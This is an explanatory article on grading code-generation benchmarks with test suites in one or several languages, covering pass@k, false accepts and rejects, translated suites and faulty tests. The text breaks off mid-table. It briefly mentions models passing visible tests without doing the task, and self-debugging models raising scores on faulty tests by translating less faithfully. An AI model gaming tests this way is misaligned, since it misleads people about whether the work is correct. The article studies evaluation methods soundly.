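# Grading one coding task with several test suites or in several programming languages

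## How tests grade a program

A coding benchmark is a fixed set of programming tasks that researchers use to compare language models, which are AI systems that write text and code. Each task has a written description and a way to check answers. The benchmark usually runs the model's program on test inputs and accepts it if its outputs match those of a correct program. Most benchmarks check each task once, with one set of tests in one programming language. Others check the same task again, with a second set of tests or with new solutions in other languages, and the results do not always agree.

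Grading by tests took its present form with HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced it to measure Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI. Earlier work on translating code and pseudocode had already used tests, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, but most researchers at the time scored a generated program by how closely its text matched a reference solution. That works badly because a huge number of very different programs can correctly solve the same task. When Chen and colleagues computed BLEU, a standard score for the overlap between two texts, wrong programs often scored higher than correct ones.

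### From task to verdict

A test case is one input or action together with the result that a correct program must give. A test suite is a set of test cases that the grader runs together on one program. HumanEval's suites are small, with 7.7 test cases per problem on average.

*MultiPL-E* (Cassano, Gouwar and colleagues, 2022) shows problem 136 of HumanEval with an answer from Codex. The model receives the first line of a Python function and a comment asking it to return the largest negative integer and the smallest positive integer in a list, with None (Python's "no value") for either one that the list lacks. Codex's function splits the list into negatives and positives, replaces an empty half with None, then takes the maximum of the first half and the minimum of the second. For the list 1, 3, 4, 5, 6, −2 it correctly returns −2 and 1. For 2, 4, 1, 3, 5, 7 the right answer is None and 1,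 but the function crashes because the list has no negatives and Python cannot take the maximum of None. The paper shows three of the problem's 12 test cases, and the function fails two of them. The verdict, which is the decision to accept or reject a program after the suite has run, is a rejection.

HumanEval uses all-or-nothing scoring, so a program counts as correct only if it passes every test. The alternative is to report the program's pass rate, the share of test cases it passes.

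Expected results often come from a reference solution, a program that the benchmark's makers take to be correct, so any mistake in it becomes a mistake in the grading. For ten compute-heavy tasks, *PerfArena* (Rua, Mersha and colleagues, 2026) ran reference programs in C++ and used their outputs as the expected results for solutions in all seven of its languages.

Graders run generated programs in a sandbox, an environment cut off from the rest of the machine, because nobody knows in advance what a program will do. *Multi-LCB* (Ivanova, Zadorozhny and colleagues, 2026) grades contest problems in twelve languages with a set-up that is typical today. Its harness compiles the program if the language needs it, allows 6 seconds and 4 GB of memory per test case, and blocks the network. A program can therefore fail for several reasons. Rua and colleagues record wrong answers, crashes, compile errors,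 and overruns of time or memory as separate verdicts, although all of them count as failures.

Time limits can affect scores considerably. In *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2021) collected 10,000 problems from practice and contest websites, and Chen and colleagues tested Codex on them with a 3-second limit. With 1,000 attempts per problem, Codex solved 3.2% of the hardest group. The figure would have been 5.9% if programs that ran out of time on some test but gave no wrong answers had also counted.

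A grader that compares outputs strictly as text rejects a correct program for one extra space. While building PerfArena, Rua and colleagues read rejected programs by hand and found 15 whose output differed from the reference only in formatting, letter case or the order of lines. Their grader now ignores such differences when the task doesn't specify these details, and it tolerates small errors in decimal numbers.

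A test suite can also be visible or hidden. The model can read or run the tests in a visible suite while it works, but it never sees a hidden suite, which is used only for grading. MBPP, another set of short Python problems, originally included the grading tests in the task description; Cassano and colleagues removed them so that they could serve as hidden tests. HumanEval mostly keeps its tests out of the description, but the list 2, 4, 1, 3, 5, 7 is also a worked example in problem 136, so Codex failed a case even though the description included the answer.

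Visible tests are a legitimate way to filter programs before grading. Each APPS problem comes with three examples, and Chen and colleagues generated 1,000 programs per problem, discarded those that failed the examples, and graded the rest on the full suite. On introductory problems, this raised the success rate of a single submission from 4.1% to 22.8%. Most problems remained unsolved, so three examples were a weak substitute for the full suite. A model can also write a program that passes the visible tests without doing the task, which is one form of test gaming.

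### Counting attempts: pass@k

Language models usually generate text partly at random, so a model can write a correct program on one attempt at a task and an incorrect one on another. The most common score, pass@1, is the share of tasks solved by a single attempt, or that share averaged over repeated attempts. More generally, pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts passes the suite, averaged over all tasks.

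Drawing exactly k programs per task gives a noisy estimate. Chen and colleagues instead draw a larger number n (they used 200), count the c programs that pass, and compute

$$\text{pass@}k = \underset{\text{tasks}}{\text{mean}}\left[1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

The lower binomial coefficient is the number of ways to pick k programs out of n, and the upper one is the number of ways to pick k programs that all fail. Their ratio is the chance that a random pick of k programs contains no success. If 2 of 10 programs pass, pass@1 is 1 − 8/10 = 20%, which equals c/n. There are 120 ways to pick three programs, and 56 of them contain only failures, so pass@3 is 1 − 56/120 = 53.3%. Chen and colleagues show that the shortcut 1 − (1 − 0.2)³, which gives 48.8%, is biased.

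The score depends heavily on k. The largest Codex model scored 28.8% on HumanEval at k = 1, 46.8% at k = 10 and 72.3% at k = 100. Achieving the last score in practice would require someone to pick the right program out of a hundred, which Chen and colleagues compare to a choice by an oracle that already knows the tests. Someone who takes the first program gets pass@1. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) still uses the formula, with k = 1, a single attempt per problem and the randomness switched off, while Ivanova and colleagues average pass@1 over ten runs. Extra attempts reduce the noise that comes from the model but don't correct errors in the test suite.

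### What a finite suite can prove

A failed test proves a program wrong if the expected result is right and the comparison is fair, but passing every test proves only that the program is right on the inputs in the suite. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Dijkstra (1970) gave the example of a circuit, in a computer at his university, that multiplied two 27-bit whole numbers. Testing all 2⁵⁴ possible multiplications would have taken more than 10,000 years, even though each took only some tens of microseconds. Any feasible test covers a negligible part of them and may miss whole classes of critical inputs. Dijkstra therefore concluded that testing can reveal bugs but can never establish that there are none.

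Dijkstra meant this for a mechanism that the tester treats as a black box, looking only at its inputs and outputs, which is how a benchmark treats a program. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out, as an exception, that a function with few possible inputs can be tested completely. It also points out that even a formal proof shows only that a program conforms to a specification, which may be wrong or incomplete. This second point applies more directly to benchmarks, where the specification is usually a paragraph of English and the tests are based on someone's interpretation of it.

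A suite can therefore err by accepting a wrong program (a false accept) or rejecting a correct one (a false reject). Codex's function for problem 136 would have been a false accept if the suite had contained only lists with both negative and positive numbers.

Some APPS problems have only two test cases. Hendrycks and colleagues checked by hand the GPT-Neo programs that passed them and found that 8 of the 12 were wrong. For problems with three test cases, 1 of 6 accepted programs was wrong. Many of the two-test problems ask for YES or NO, which a model can guess. The paper gives the false-positive rate for two tests as under 1% because it divides the 8 by all 886 wrong programs rather than by the 12 accepted ones. Both calculations are correct, but it is more useful for a leaderboard reader to know that two thirds of the accepted programs in this group were wrong.

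Other work calculates the rate as a share of accepted programs. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) submitted 216 repairs that had passed its own tests to the official judge of LeetCode, a website of programming exercises. LeetCode's larger hidden suite rejected 4 of them, or 1.85%. This figure is not comparable to the "under 1%" from APPS, which has a different denominator.

False rejects occur when a test requires something that the description does not, or when the expected result is wrong. They are easy to overlook because a suite that rejects everything has no false accepts. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) reports that suites written by language models rejected nearly all wrong solutions but accepted only 4–44% of the correct ones.

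### Three ways to add a check

A benchmark's makers can write more tests of the same kind, which run the same function on more inputs. Under all-or-nothing scoring, an extra test can turn an acceptance into a rejection but never the reverse, so it can remove false accepts and add false rejects. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) enlarged HumanEval's suites, and almost all scores dropped, by up to 19.3% at pass@1 and up to 28.9% at pass@100. The bigger drop at k = 100 is expected, because a hundred attempts give more chances for a wrong program to pass a small suite.

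They can also test another property, such as speed, security, or whether the rest of a large program still works. PerfArena has two sets of tests for each problem, one to decide whether a solution is correct and another to measure its running time, memory and energy use. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real bug repairs in Python projects, with the human developer's fix as the reference solution for each. It combines two lists of tests into one verdict. Brand and Denain (2025) explain in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* that the fail-to-pass tests fail because of the bug and must pass after the repair, while the pass-to-pass tests passed before the repair and must still pass after it. The pass-to-pass tests guard against a repair that breaks something else, although Brand and Denain note that a passing repair may still add bugs that the existing tests do not cover.

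The remaining option is to set the same task in another programming language. Unlike adding tests, this requires the model to write a new program, so a passing Java solution is evidence that the model can do the task in Java, but not that its Python solution was right. Cassano and colleagues used small compilers to translate Python test suites into 18 other languages. Ivanova and colleagues use a language-neutral suite, in which every test has plain text input and output, so the same tests run on a program in any language.

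Sometimes a model's solution passes in one language and its solution in another fails. The model may know the second language less well, but it's also possible that translation broke a test or that a time limit shared by all the languages is too tight for a slow one. On one task in PerfArena, the median Python solution ran about 51 times as long as the median C++ solution.

### From several verdicts to one score

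Testing one task with two suites in three languages gives six results, which a benchmark has to combine into one number. Suppose a model writes programs for a task in Python, Java and Rust, and suites A and B have 10 tests each. The Python program passes all 10 tests in both suites. The Java program passes all 10 in A and 7 in B, and the Rust program passes 9 in each.

Let p be the number of tests in suite s that the program in language l passes, and let n be the number of tests in s. Let a be 1 if p = n and 0 otherwise, and let L be the number of languages.

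| Rule | Formula | Result | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean pass rate | $\sum p_{l,s} / \sum n_{l,s}$ | 55/60 = 91.7% | What share of all the individual tests did the programs pass? |
| All tests of one suite (A) | $\frac{1}{L}\sum_l a_{l,A}$ | 2 of 3 | How many programs would a benchmark with suite A alone accept? |
| All tests of every suite | $\frac{1}{L}\sum_l \prod_s a_{l,s}$ | 1 of 3 | In how many programs did neither suite find a fault? |
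| Every language | $\prod_l \prod_s a_{l,s}$ | 0 | Did the model solve the task in all three languages? |
| Worst language | $\min_l \prod_s a_{l,s}$ | 0 | How does the model do in its weakest language? |

The mean pass rate is 91.7%, even though two of the three programs are faulty. The programs' ranking also depends on the grading rule. The Rust program passed 18 tests in total and the Java program 17, but suite A alone accepts Java and rejects Rust. The mean pass rate also depends on the sizes of the suites. If suite B had 100 tests and suite A still had 10, B would account for ten elevenths of the result, unless the benchmark computed a pass rate for each suite and averaged the two.

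The value of a partial pass depends on the task. On a YES-or-NO problem with evenly split answers, a program that always prints YES passes half the tests. The case for partial credit is better for larger programs, and there is evidence on it from 2026. On APPS, GPT-Neo passed 14.7% of the test cases on introductory problems and solved 3.9% of the problems. On competition problems, it passed 6.5% of the test cases and solved none. Chen and colleagues dropped the average share of test cases passed when they used APPS. They said it had been included only to reduce variance, because almost every all-or-nothing score was close to zero.

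In the example the last two rules both give 0, but over a whole benchmark they can give different scores. "Every language" is the share of tasks that the model solves in all languages, and "worst language" is the lowest of its scores in the separate languages. If a benchmark has ten tasks in three languages, and the model fails a different task in each language, it scores 90% in its worst language but solves only 7 of the 10 tasks in every language.

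In the scores of Ivanova and colleagues, the choice of rule can change which model ranks first. In Python alone, Qwen3-235B-Thinking (74.0%) beats GPT-OSS-120B (71.1%) and DeepSeek-R1 (66.3%). GPT-OSS-120B has the highest average over twelve languages, at 67.8%. When each model is judged by its worst language, DeepSeek-R1 leads with 55.0% in Go, followed by GPT-OSS-120B with 54.1% in Scala and Qwen3 with 47.7% in Rust. The 0.9-point gap between DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B is smaller than the variation between runs, about 3 points, so it is better treated as a tie.

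Any table of scores by language shows the worst language. Calculating the "every language" score requires the pass or fail results for each task. A table of averages gives only an upper limit, which is the score in the worst language. GPT-OSS-120B, for example, cannot have solved more than about 54% of the tasks in all twelve languages. Adding languages to a benchmark can lower the "every language" score but never raise it, so results over three languages and over twelve are not comparable.

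## 2020–2022: one problem and its tests translated into many languages

### Judging a translation by running it

A code translation system takes a function in one programming language and writes an equivalent function in another. Until 2020, most researchers also scored translations by textual overlap, usually with BLEU. In *Unsupervised Translation of Programming Languages* (2020), Lachaux, Roziere and colleagues ran the translated functions instead. Their model, TransCoder, from Facebook AI Research, translates between C++, Java and Python and learned from public code without any pairs of matching programs.

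To grade the model's translations, Lachaux and colleagues took 852 functions that GeeksforGeeks, a website of programming exercises, offers in all three languages. They generated a test script for each function in each language. Each script contains the website's function as the reference solution and a gap for the model's translation, and it runs both on the same ten random inputs. A translation counts as correct only if its output matches the reference solution's on all ten inputs, and Lachaux and colleagues called the share of correct translations computational accuracy.

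Random inputs can make a weak test. One function in the set checks whether a number written as a string is divisible by 13. Given random letters, it could always return False, and so could a wrong translation. The scripts therefore draw some strings from letters, some from digits and some from only 0 and 1. The team also checked by hand every function that returned the same result on all ten inputs. Whole-number results must match exactly, and decimal results must match approximately. If a function returns nothing, the script compares the changes it made to its arguments.

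When TransCoder translated from C++ to Java, 3.1% of its translations were identical to the reference, but its computational accuracy, the share of translations that gave the right outputs, was 60.9%. BLEU was also a poor guide to correctness. It was almost the same for C++ to Python (70.1) and Java to Python (68.1), while computational accuracy was 44.5% and 35.0% respectively.

These scores come from a narrow range of programs. For *The test set for the TransCoder system*, Davis (2020) read the Java functions and found no class definitions and few or no functions that call another function from the same program. Of the first 100, 45 used only features that students learn in the first month or so of a Java course, and Java and C++ handle these features in nearly the same way. The Python versions average about 11 lines. Davis concluded that the evaluation gives no information about code with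 the missing features.

TransCoder's scripts needed a separate reference solution in every language. *Leveraging Automated Unit Tests for Unsupervised Code Translation*, a 2021 follow-up, translated the tests instead. A tool generated tests for Java functions. Simple scripts were enough to rewrite them in Python and C++ because the tests contained only simple inputs and assertions (statements that stop the program with an error if they are false). The researchers used these tests to remove bad translations from the training data, and computational accuracy rose by 12.6 percentage points on average.

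### Compiling a problem into 18 languages

In 2022 Cassano and colleagues used the same property of simple tests to translate HumanEval and MBPP. MultiPL-E's compilers can be small, about 200 lines each, because they never translate a solution. Writing the solution is the model's job. The shortest compiler, for Racket, has 38 lines and the longest, for Swift, has 479. Each one handles a problem in these steps:

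1. It rewrites the function's first line, with its name and arguments, in the syntax of the new language. Perl functions have no named arguments, so the compiler adds code that takes the arguments from Perl's special array and names them.
2. If the language requires declared types, it translates Python's optional type annotations. Cassano and colleagues added annotations to the few HumanEval problems that lacked them. MBPP has none, so they inferred the types from the values in the assertions.
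3. It converts every value in the tests, working inwards through nested structures. It can handle numbers, strings, lists, tuples (Python's fixed groups of values) and dictionaries, but not tests that pass a function as a value.
4. It chooses a comparison that looks inside data structures. Python's `==` compares two lists item by item, whereas the usual operator in JavaScript asks whether they are the same object in memory. The JavaScript tests therefore import an equality function from a testing library.
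5. It converts the values in the worked examples, known as doctests, but keeps their Python layout, because many languages have no standard format for such examples.
6. It replaces Python terms in the description. A "list" becomes a "vector" in C++. Perl has no True and False, so a description that asks for them asks the Perl programmer for 1 and an empty string.

Step 3 is not purely mechanical, because languages represent values differently. In problem 136, the one Codex got wrong, the right answer for one list without negative numbers is None and 1. Rust has a type for values that may be missing, so the compiler has to write the 1 as `Some(1)`. In R, most programmers use vectors, which cannot be nested or hold mixed types, so the compiler uses a vector where the types allow and an R list elsewhere.

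### One assertion in Java

Athiwaratkun, Gouda and colleagues built a similar converter at Amazon, described in *Multi-lingual Evaluation of Code Generation Models* (2022). Their main benchmark, MBXP, is MBPP in Python and 12 other languages. They also converted HumanEval and MathQA, a set of mathematical word problems. They illustrate the conversion with an MBPP problem that asks for the binomial coefficient, the number of ways to choose k things out of n. Its first test is `assert binomial_coeff(5, 2) == 10`.

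Java has no functions outside classes, so the converter creates a class `BinomialCoeff` and renames the function to `binomialCoeff`, following Java's naming style. Java also needs types, and all the values in the problem's three assertions are whole numbers, so the converter declares both arguments and the result as `int`. If some values of an argument had been decimals, it would have used the more general type.

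The assertion becomes part of a separate class with its own main program. That program stores the result with `int x0 = BinomialCoeff.binomialCoeff(5, 2);` and compares `x0` with 10. If they differ, it throws an exception with a message that test case 0 did not pass.

The paper's illustration makes the comparison with `x0.equals(10)`. This would not compile in Java, because a plain `int` has no methods, while `x0 == 10` would work. Athiwaratkun and colleagues' models did solve Java problems, so the tests they ran presumably made the comparison another way. If the suite had used the printed line, all Java solutions to this problem would have failed, even correct ones.

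### What does not carry over

Python integers have no size limit, but a Java `int` cannot exceed 2,147,483,647. The Java solution that Athiwaratkun and colleagues print for the binomial problem multiplies before it divides. For n = 30 and k = 15, the answer, 155,117,520, fits into an `int`, but the last multiplication gives 2,326,762,800, which does not. Java reports no error, and the function returns −131,213,633. The same steps in Python give the right answer. A test with these inputs would be fair, since a more careful Java program can pass it, but it would make the problem harder in Java than in Python. For n = 34 and k = 17, the answer is 2,333,606,220, so no Java function that returns an `int` can pass. The three original assertions use numbers no larger than 10, so they don't expose this difference between the languages.

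Differences between languages' data types matter more when researchers add tests. *A Multi-Language Perspective on the Robustness of LLM Code Generation* (2025) converted an enlarged Python test suite for HumanEval into C++, Java and JavaScript. The conversion had to handle lists that mix numbers and strings, which C++ and Java do not allow, and Python's integers, which have no size limit.

MultiPL-E has to leave out some HumanEval problems. Cassano and colleagues excluded 3 of the 164 because their descriptions contain Python helper functions, and they replaced random tests with fixed ones in 2 others. Five problems use types such as `Any`, which accepts every kind of value and has no counterpart in most languages with strict types. This leaves between 156 and 161 problems, depending on the language. The *MultiPL-E HumanEval* documentation page for EvalScope, an evaluation tool, lists 161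 for Ruby, 160 for Scala, 158 for Swift and 156 for Rust and D. A model that solved the same 70 problems in Ruby and Rust would score 43.5% in Ruby and 44.9% in Rust. This effect is small, but many differences between languages' scores are also small.

Cassano and colleagues left out C and SQL because these languages lack natural counterparts for Python's data types. Language-neutral suites, like that of Ivanova and colleagues, and black-box tests of whole programs don't require converting those types.

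### Rules or human translators

*CodeGeeX* (2023) introduced a code-writing model of that name and HumanEval-X, a benchmark with the 164 HumanEval problems in Python, C++, Java, JavaScript and Go. The benchmark's makers rewrote each problem's description, tests and reference solution by hand, which gives 820 problem-solution pairs.

A human translator can notice when a correct Java program would naturally produce a different result. Python's function for writing a number in binary puts "0b" in front of the digits and Java's does not, so HumanEval-X omits the prefix from the expected results in Java. A converter that copies values exactly would keep the prefix and reject any Java program that relied on the standard function, unless the problem description asked for the prefix.

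| | MultiPL-E | MBXP and its sister sets | HumanEval-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python source | HumanEval, MBPP | MBPP, HumanEval, MathQA | HumanEval |
| Other languages | 18 | 12 | 4 |
| Translation of tests | by rules | by rules | by hand |
| Reference solutions in the other languages | none | generated by a model | written by people |

Cassano and colleagues chose rules partly because they consider manual translation error-prone. A mistake in a rule affects every problem that uses the rule, but one correction fixes them all. A mistake in manual translation usually affects only one problem, and someone has to find each one separately.

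Reference solutions make such errors easier to find, because if a correct Java program fails the Java tests, the tests are wrong. MultiPL-E supplies no reference solutions for this check.

Later benchmarks extended both approaches. *OctoPack* (2023) introduced HumanEvalPack, a version of HumanEval that people translated into five languages, including Rust. HumanEval-XL varies both the programming language and the human language of the description. McEval covers 40 programming languages with problems that do not come from HumanEval or MBPP. *Bootstrapping Niche Multilingual Code Translation via Reinforcement Learning with Execution-Based Verifiable Supervision* (2026) uses MultiPL-E's rule-based converter, which now supports 25 languages, to produce the tests for a new code translation benchmark.

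### What the first results showed

Cassano and colleagues tested a newer version of Codex and two open models, CodeGen and InCoder. On HumanEval in Python, Codex had a pass@1 of 45.9%. It scored 2.3 points higher in JavaScript, a difference that was not statistically significant, and its scores in C++, Scala and TypeScript were also close to its Python score. It exceeded 40% in Lua, which accounts for only 0.2% of activity on GitHub.

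The result did not fully hold on MBPP, where Codex scored significantly higher in Python than in every other language. MBPP's descriptions contain no worked examples, and Cassano and colleagues suspect that this hurts some languages more than others. When they removed the examples from HumanEval, scores fell significantly.

Small choices in the translated description also changed the scores. Codex's score in Perl fell by 8 points when the description left out the code that names the function's arguments. A different comment style raised its score by 1.9 points in Racket and lowered it by 3.1 points in PHP. A gap of two or three points between languages may therefore come from how someone wrote the compiler.

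OpenAI kept Codex's training data secret, so outsiders could not know which programming languages it included. Athiwaratkun and colleagues trained their own models, some on Python, Java or JavaScript alone and others on all three. These models also wrote programs that passed the tests in languages they had not been trained on, such as Ruby, PHP and Kotlin.

Athiwaratkun and colleagues suggest that the models learned these languages from "spillover" in the training data. They had selected files by extension and checked their syntax, but a Python file can still contain JavaScript inside a string or mention another language in a comment. Consistent with this, the Python model did well in Java, while the Java model solved almost nothing in Python, presumably because Java files rarely contain Python. The explanation remains a hypothesis because they did not remove the foreign code and train again.

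Models trained on all three languages usually did better than single-language models once they were large enough, at 2.7 and 13 billion parameters. Both kinds were trained on the same amount of text per language, so the three-language models were trained on three times as much text in total.

In another experiment, Athiwaratkun and colleagues gave models a correct Python solution before the Java task. The Java-only model's pass@1 rose from 20% to 36%, although this model could hardly write Python. On MathQA, where the solutions are simple arithmetic, the Java pass@100 of the 13-billion-parameter model trained on three languages rose from 18% to 96%.

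This weakens Cassano and colleagues' argument about contamination, which occurs when a model was trained on a benchmark's answers. They argue that memorised answers had a negligible effect on Codex, because it did as well on the new JavaScript problems as on the old Python ones. But a model that has memorised a Python solution might be able to translate it into JavaScript, so the result is better evidence against memorised JavaScript solutions than against memorised Python ones.

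### Faulty tests and mixed verdicts

Suppose the real Java suite had contained the line `x0.equals(10)`, and a model wrote correct binomial functions in Python and Java. The Python function would pass, and the Java function would fail to compile together with its test. The benchmark would give a mixed verdict, accepting the task in one language and rejecting it in another. This could be mistaken for a weakness in the model's Java, but any other model would have received the same verdict. If all models solve a problem in several languages and none solves it in another, the test for that language may be faulty, although the problem may simply be harder there, as with the integer limit.

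The best-documented errors of this kind are in TransCoder's test set. Lachaux and colleagues checked their scripts by inserting a second copy of the reference solution where the translation would go and keeping only scripts with a perfect score. This catches scripts that crash or take too long, but it cannot catch a wrong reference solution, because the solution is compared only with a copy of itself.

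*Explain-then-Translate* (2023) reports faults in more than 25% of the items for translation from C++ to Python, in a set of 567 programs:

| Fault | Programs affected |
|---|---|
| Wrong Python reference solution | more than 100 |
| Exact comparison of numbers that different functions round differently | more than 40 |
| Comparison of placeholders for "largest possible integer" | about 12 |
| Inputs that make no sense for the task, such as letters where the function expects digits | 7 |
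| Wrong or non-standard C++ original | about 5 |

More than 60 of the wrong reference solutions used `/` in Python where the translation needed `//`. In C++, dividing one whole number by another gives a whole number, so `(3 + 4) / 2` is 3, but in Python it is 3.5. When the reference solution has this mistake, the script rejects the correct translation and accepts one with the same mistake.

After the researchers repaired the set, the score of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, rose from 80.8% to 90%, so faults in the benchmark had caused nearly half of its apparent failures. With five other prompting methods, the score rose by between 7 and 10.4 points. GPT-3.5 must have passed many of the faulty items even before the repair, because a model that failed all of them would have scored below 75%.

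Faulty tests can also reward the wrong behaviour. Self-debug, a method in which the model revises its program after seeing test results, had scored 92.5% on the unrepaired set. *Explain-then-Translate* argues that when a test is wrong, a model with this feedback can improve its score only by translating less faithfully. This is an inference, because nobody ran self-debug on the repaired set for the comparison.

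The repaired comparison accepts results that differ by up to about 0.1%, and for the placeholder cases it treats any two results above 100 million as equal. Both changes remove false rejects, but they can also let wrong programs pass.

A separate audit gives a similar rate for Python. For *Exploring and Unleashing the Power of Large Language Models* (2024), four programmers cleaned the TransCoder functions that had tests, and at least two people checked each correction. They found 252 errors: 132 in Python, 58 in Java and 62 in C++. That is 28 errors per 100 test scripts in Python, 12 in Java and 13 in C++. Before this cleaning, comparisons of models across target languages therefore partly reflected how many errors each language's scripts contained.

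*ExeCoder* (2025) describes further repairs to the same set. Some reference functions returned a whole number where their counterparts in other languages returned true or false. Java cannot compare the two types, so the test could not run even on a correct translation. An extra comma stopped one script from compiling.

Even a low rate of faulty test suites matters when a benchmark has many languages. If 2% of the suites in each language were faulty, and the faults were independent, 32% of the tasks in a 19-language benchmark would have at least one faulty suite (1 − 0.98¹⁹). If each faulty suite rejected all correct programs, an "every language" score could not exceed about 68%. The faults probably cluster in the problems that are hardest to translate, which would reduce the score by less.

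Human translations also contained errors. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for HumanEvalPack* describes the set as similar to HumanEval-X "but with additional cleaning", and its revision history contains at least seven entries titled "Fix Rust compilation". *MORepair* (2024) adapted the C++ part of HumanEval-X and increased the average number of tests per problem from 7 to 590. Some of the human-written C++ solutions failed the new tests and needed correction.

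## 2021–2026: larger suites for short problems

### Partial passes and solved problems

The original Python suites had a simpler weakness than the translated ones: many contained too few tests to catch wrong programs. An early sign of this came from APPS, because Hendrycks and colleagues scored each model in two ways. The test case average is the mean of the pass rates on the separate problems, and strict accuracy is the all-or-nothing score. If P is the number of problems, C the number of tests for a problem and k the number of those tests that the program passes, then

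$$\text{test case average}=\frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P}\frac{k_p}{C_p}\qquad\qquad\text{strict accuracy}=\frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P}[k_p=C_p]$$

The square bracket is 1 if the program passes all the tests and 0 if it doesn't.

Over the whole test set, GPT-Neo had a test case average of 10.15% and a strict accuracy of 1.12%, a ninefold difference. The smallest model, a version of GPT-2, scored 6.16% and 0.40%. Which model ranks higher can also depend on the score used. On the 3,000 interview-level problems, GPT-Neo had a higher test case average than the larger version of GPT-2 (9.85% against 9.11%) but solved fewer problems (about 17 against about 21).

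Hendrycks and colleagues thought strict accuracy might be enough once models improved, but some researchers still report the share of tests passed as well. *An Iterative Test-and-Repair Framework for Competitive Code Generation* (2026), for example, reports it for hidden tests alongside its main score, pass@1.

A wrong program can pass many tests if it gets the common cases right. Li, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, print a problem called Backspace from Codeforces, a website that runs programming contests. Someone types a string s and may press Backspace instead of typing any of its characters, which deletes the last character still on the screen. The program must decide whether the result can be the string t. A tempting mistake is to check only whether the letters of t occur in s in the right order, as if Backspace skipped one letter and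 deleted nothing. On the four examples in the problem description, that program would give these answers:

| s | t | Right answer | Wrong program |
|---|---|---|---|
| ababa | ba | YES | YES |
| ababa | bb | NO | YES |
| aaa | aaaa | NO | NO |
| aababa | ababa | YES | YES |

The program gets three of the four pairs right and fails only the second, so a suite without that pair would accept it. Its pass rate also depends on how the tests are grouped. It passes 3 of 4 if each pair is a separate test, but 0 of 1 on Codeforces, which puts all four pairs into a single test case.

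### Checking accepted programs by hand

Li and colleagues built AlphaCode, a DeepMind system for writing contest programs, and CodeContests, a dataset to train and test it. To find out how often the tests in CodeContests and older datasets accepted wrong programs, they picked 50 problems from each dataset that their one-billion-parameter model had solved and read one accepted program per problem.

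| Dataset | Tests per problem | Wrong | Wrong or too slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 7.8 | 30% | not applicable |
| APPS | 21.0 | 60% | 70% |
| CodeContests, before new tests | 12.4 | 62% | 88% |
| CodeContests, after new tests | 203.7 | 4% | 46% |

The rate was high in CodeContests partly because Codeforces doesn't show the full text of tests longer than about 400 characters, so anyone who copies tests from the site gets mainly the short ones.

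To add tests, Li and colleagues made random changes to existing inputs, such as raising or lowering a number or swapping characters in a string. They ran 30 correct programs on each new input and kept it only if all 30 gave the same output, which became the expected result. They stopped at 200 new tests or 10 hours of processor time per problem. They also removed a problem from the evaluation sets if it had fewer than five hidden or generated tests, or if all its tests had the same answer, since a program could pass them by always printing that answer, such as YES.

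The drop from 62% to 4% is far too large to be chance, but the 4% is imprecise because it comes from 2 programs out of 50, which is compatible with a true rate of about 0.5% to 14%. The rates tend to rise with the number of attempts, and the model had 200 attempts per problem on HumanEval, 10,000 on APPS and a million on CodeContests. This makes the 4% more impressive, but it means the 30% and 60% don't apply to a single attempt by a better model.

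The new tests were much less effective at catching slow programs. Even with them, 42% of the accepted programs were correct but too slow for the contest, probably because small changes to a short input produce another short input, on which a slow program still finishes in time. Hendrycks and colleagues print a slow GPT-2 program that passes all 18 tests. It counts the even numbers among all the substrings of a string of digits by converting each substring into a number separately, and a string of 50,000 digits has about 1.25 billion substrings. A faster program would go through the string once, because a number is even exactly when its last digit is.

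### How EvalPlus enlarges a suite

*Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* introduced EvalPlus, the tool that produced the enlarged HumanEval suites, known as HumanEval+. EvalPlus works in five steps:

1. **Seed inputs.** It shows ChatGPT the reference solution and some existing inputs, and asks for inputs that are likely to expose bugs. Three prompts give about 30 seeds per problem. ChatGPT can follow conditions that random changes would usually break, for example that a string must be a palindrome.
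2. **Type-aware mutation.** It picks a seed at random and changes it in a way that suits its data type. A whole number goes up or down by 1. A list can lose, repeat or gain an item, and the items themselves can change, so [6, 8, 1] might become [6, 8, 2] or [6, 8, 8, 1]. Valid results join the pool of seeds. In up to an hour per problem, this gives about 1,000 more inputs.
3. **Validity checks.** The researchers wrote input conditions for 83 of the 164 problems, as assertions such as `n > 0`. EvalPlus discards any input that violates them, because the task doesn't define what a program should do with it.
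4. **Comparison.** It runs the model's program and the reference solution on each input and compares the outputs.
5. **Reduction.** As an option, it selects a much smaller suite that should catch nearly as many wrong programs.

The average number of tests per problem rose from 9.6 to 764.1. (The 9.6 is higher than Chen and colleagues' figure of 7.7 because it counts each random comparison in four of the problems as a test.)

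HumanEval's problem 58 shows what the extra inputs can catch. It asks for the elements that two lists share, sorted and without repeats. ChatGPT's function finds and sorts them correctly, but then converts the result into a Python set, which doesn't preserve the order. In the standard version of Python, a small set of small whole numbers comes out in order of their remainders after division by 8. The original tests printed in the paper have 2, 3 and 4 as the shared elements, which stay sorted. EvalPlus added a test in which both lists are [6, 8, 1]. The remainder of 8 is 0, so the function returns 8, 1, 6 and fails.

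### Lower scores and new rankings

With one attempt per problem and the randomness switched off, GPT-4 passed the original suite on 145 of the 164 problems (88.4%) and the enlarged suite on 125 (76.2%). The new tests therefore rejected 20 of the 145 programs, or 14%. ChatGPT dropped from 120 problems to 104, a similar proportional decrease. Li and colleagues' figure for HumanEval is higher, at 30%, but they tested a weaker model with up to 200 attempts per problem.

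The reduction step also shows which kinds of tests catch wrong programs. EvalPlus can keep enough tests to run every branch of the reference solution that the full suite runs (a branch is one of the paths a program can take at a condition). It can keep enough to catch the same mutants, which are copies of the reference solution with one deliberate bug, such as `<` changed to `<=`. Or it can keep enough to catch the same wrong programs written by other models. For GPT-4, whose own programs played no part in the selection, the results were:

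| Suite | Tests per problem | GPT-4 programs accepted | Caught, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original HumanEval | 9.6 | 145 | 0 |
| Same branches | 11.3 | 141 | 4 |
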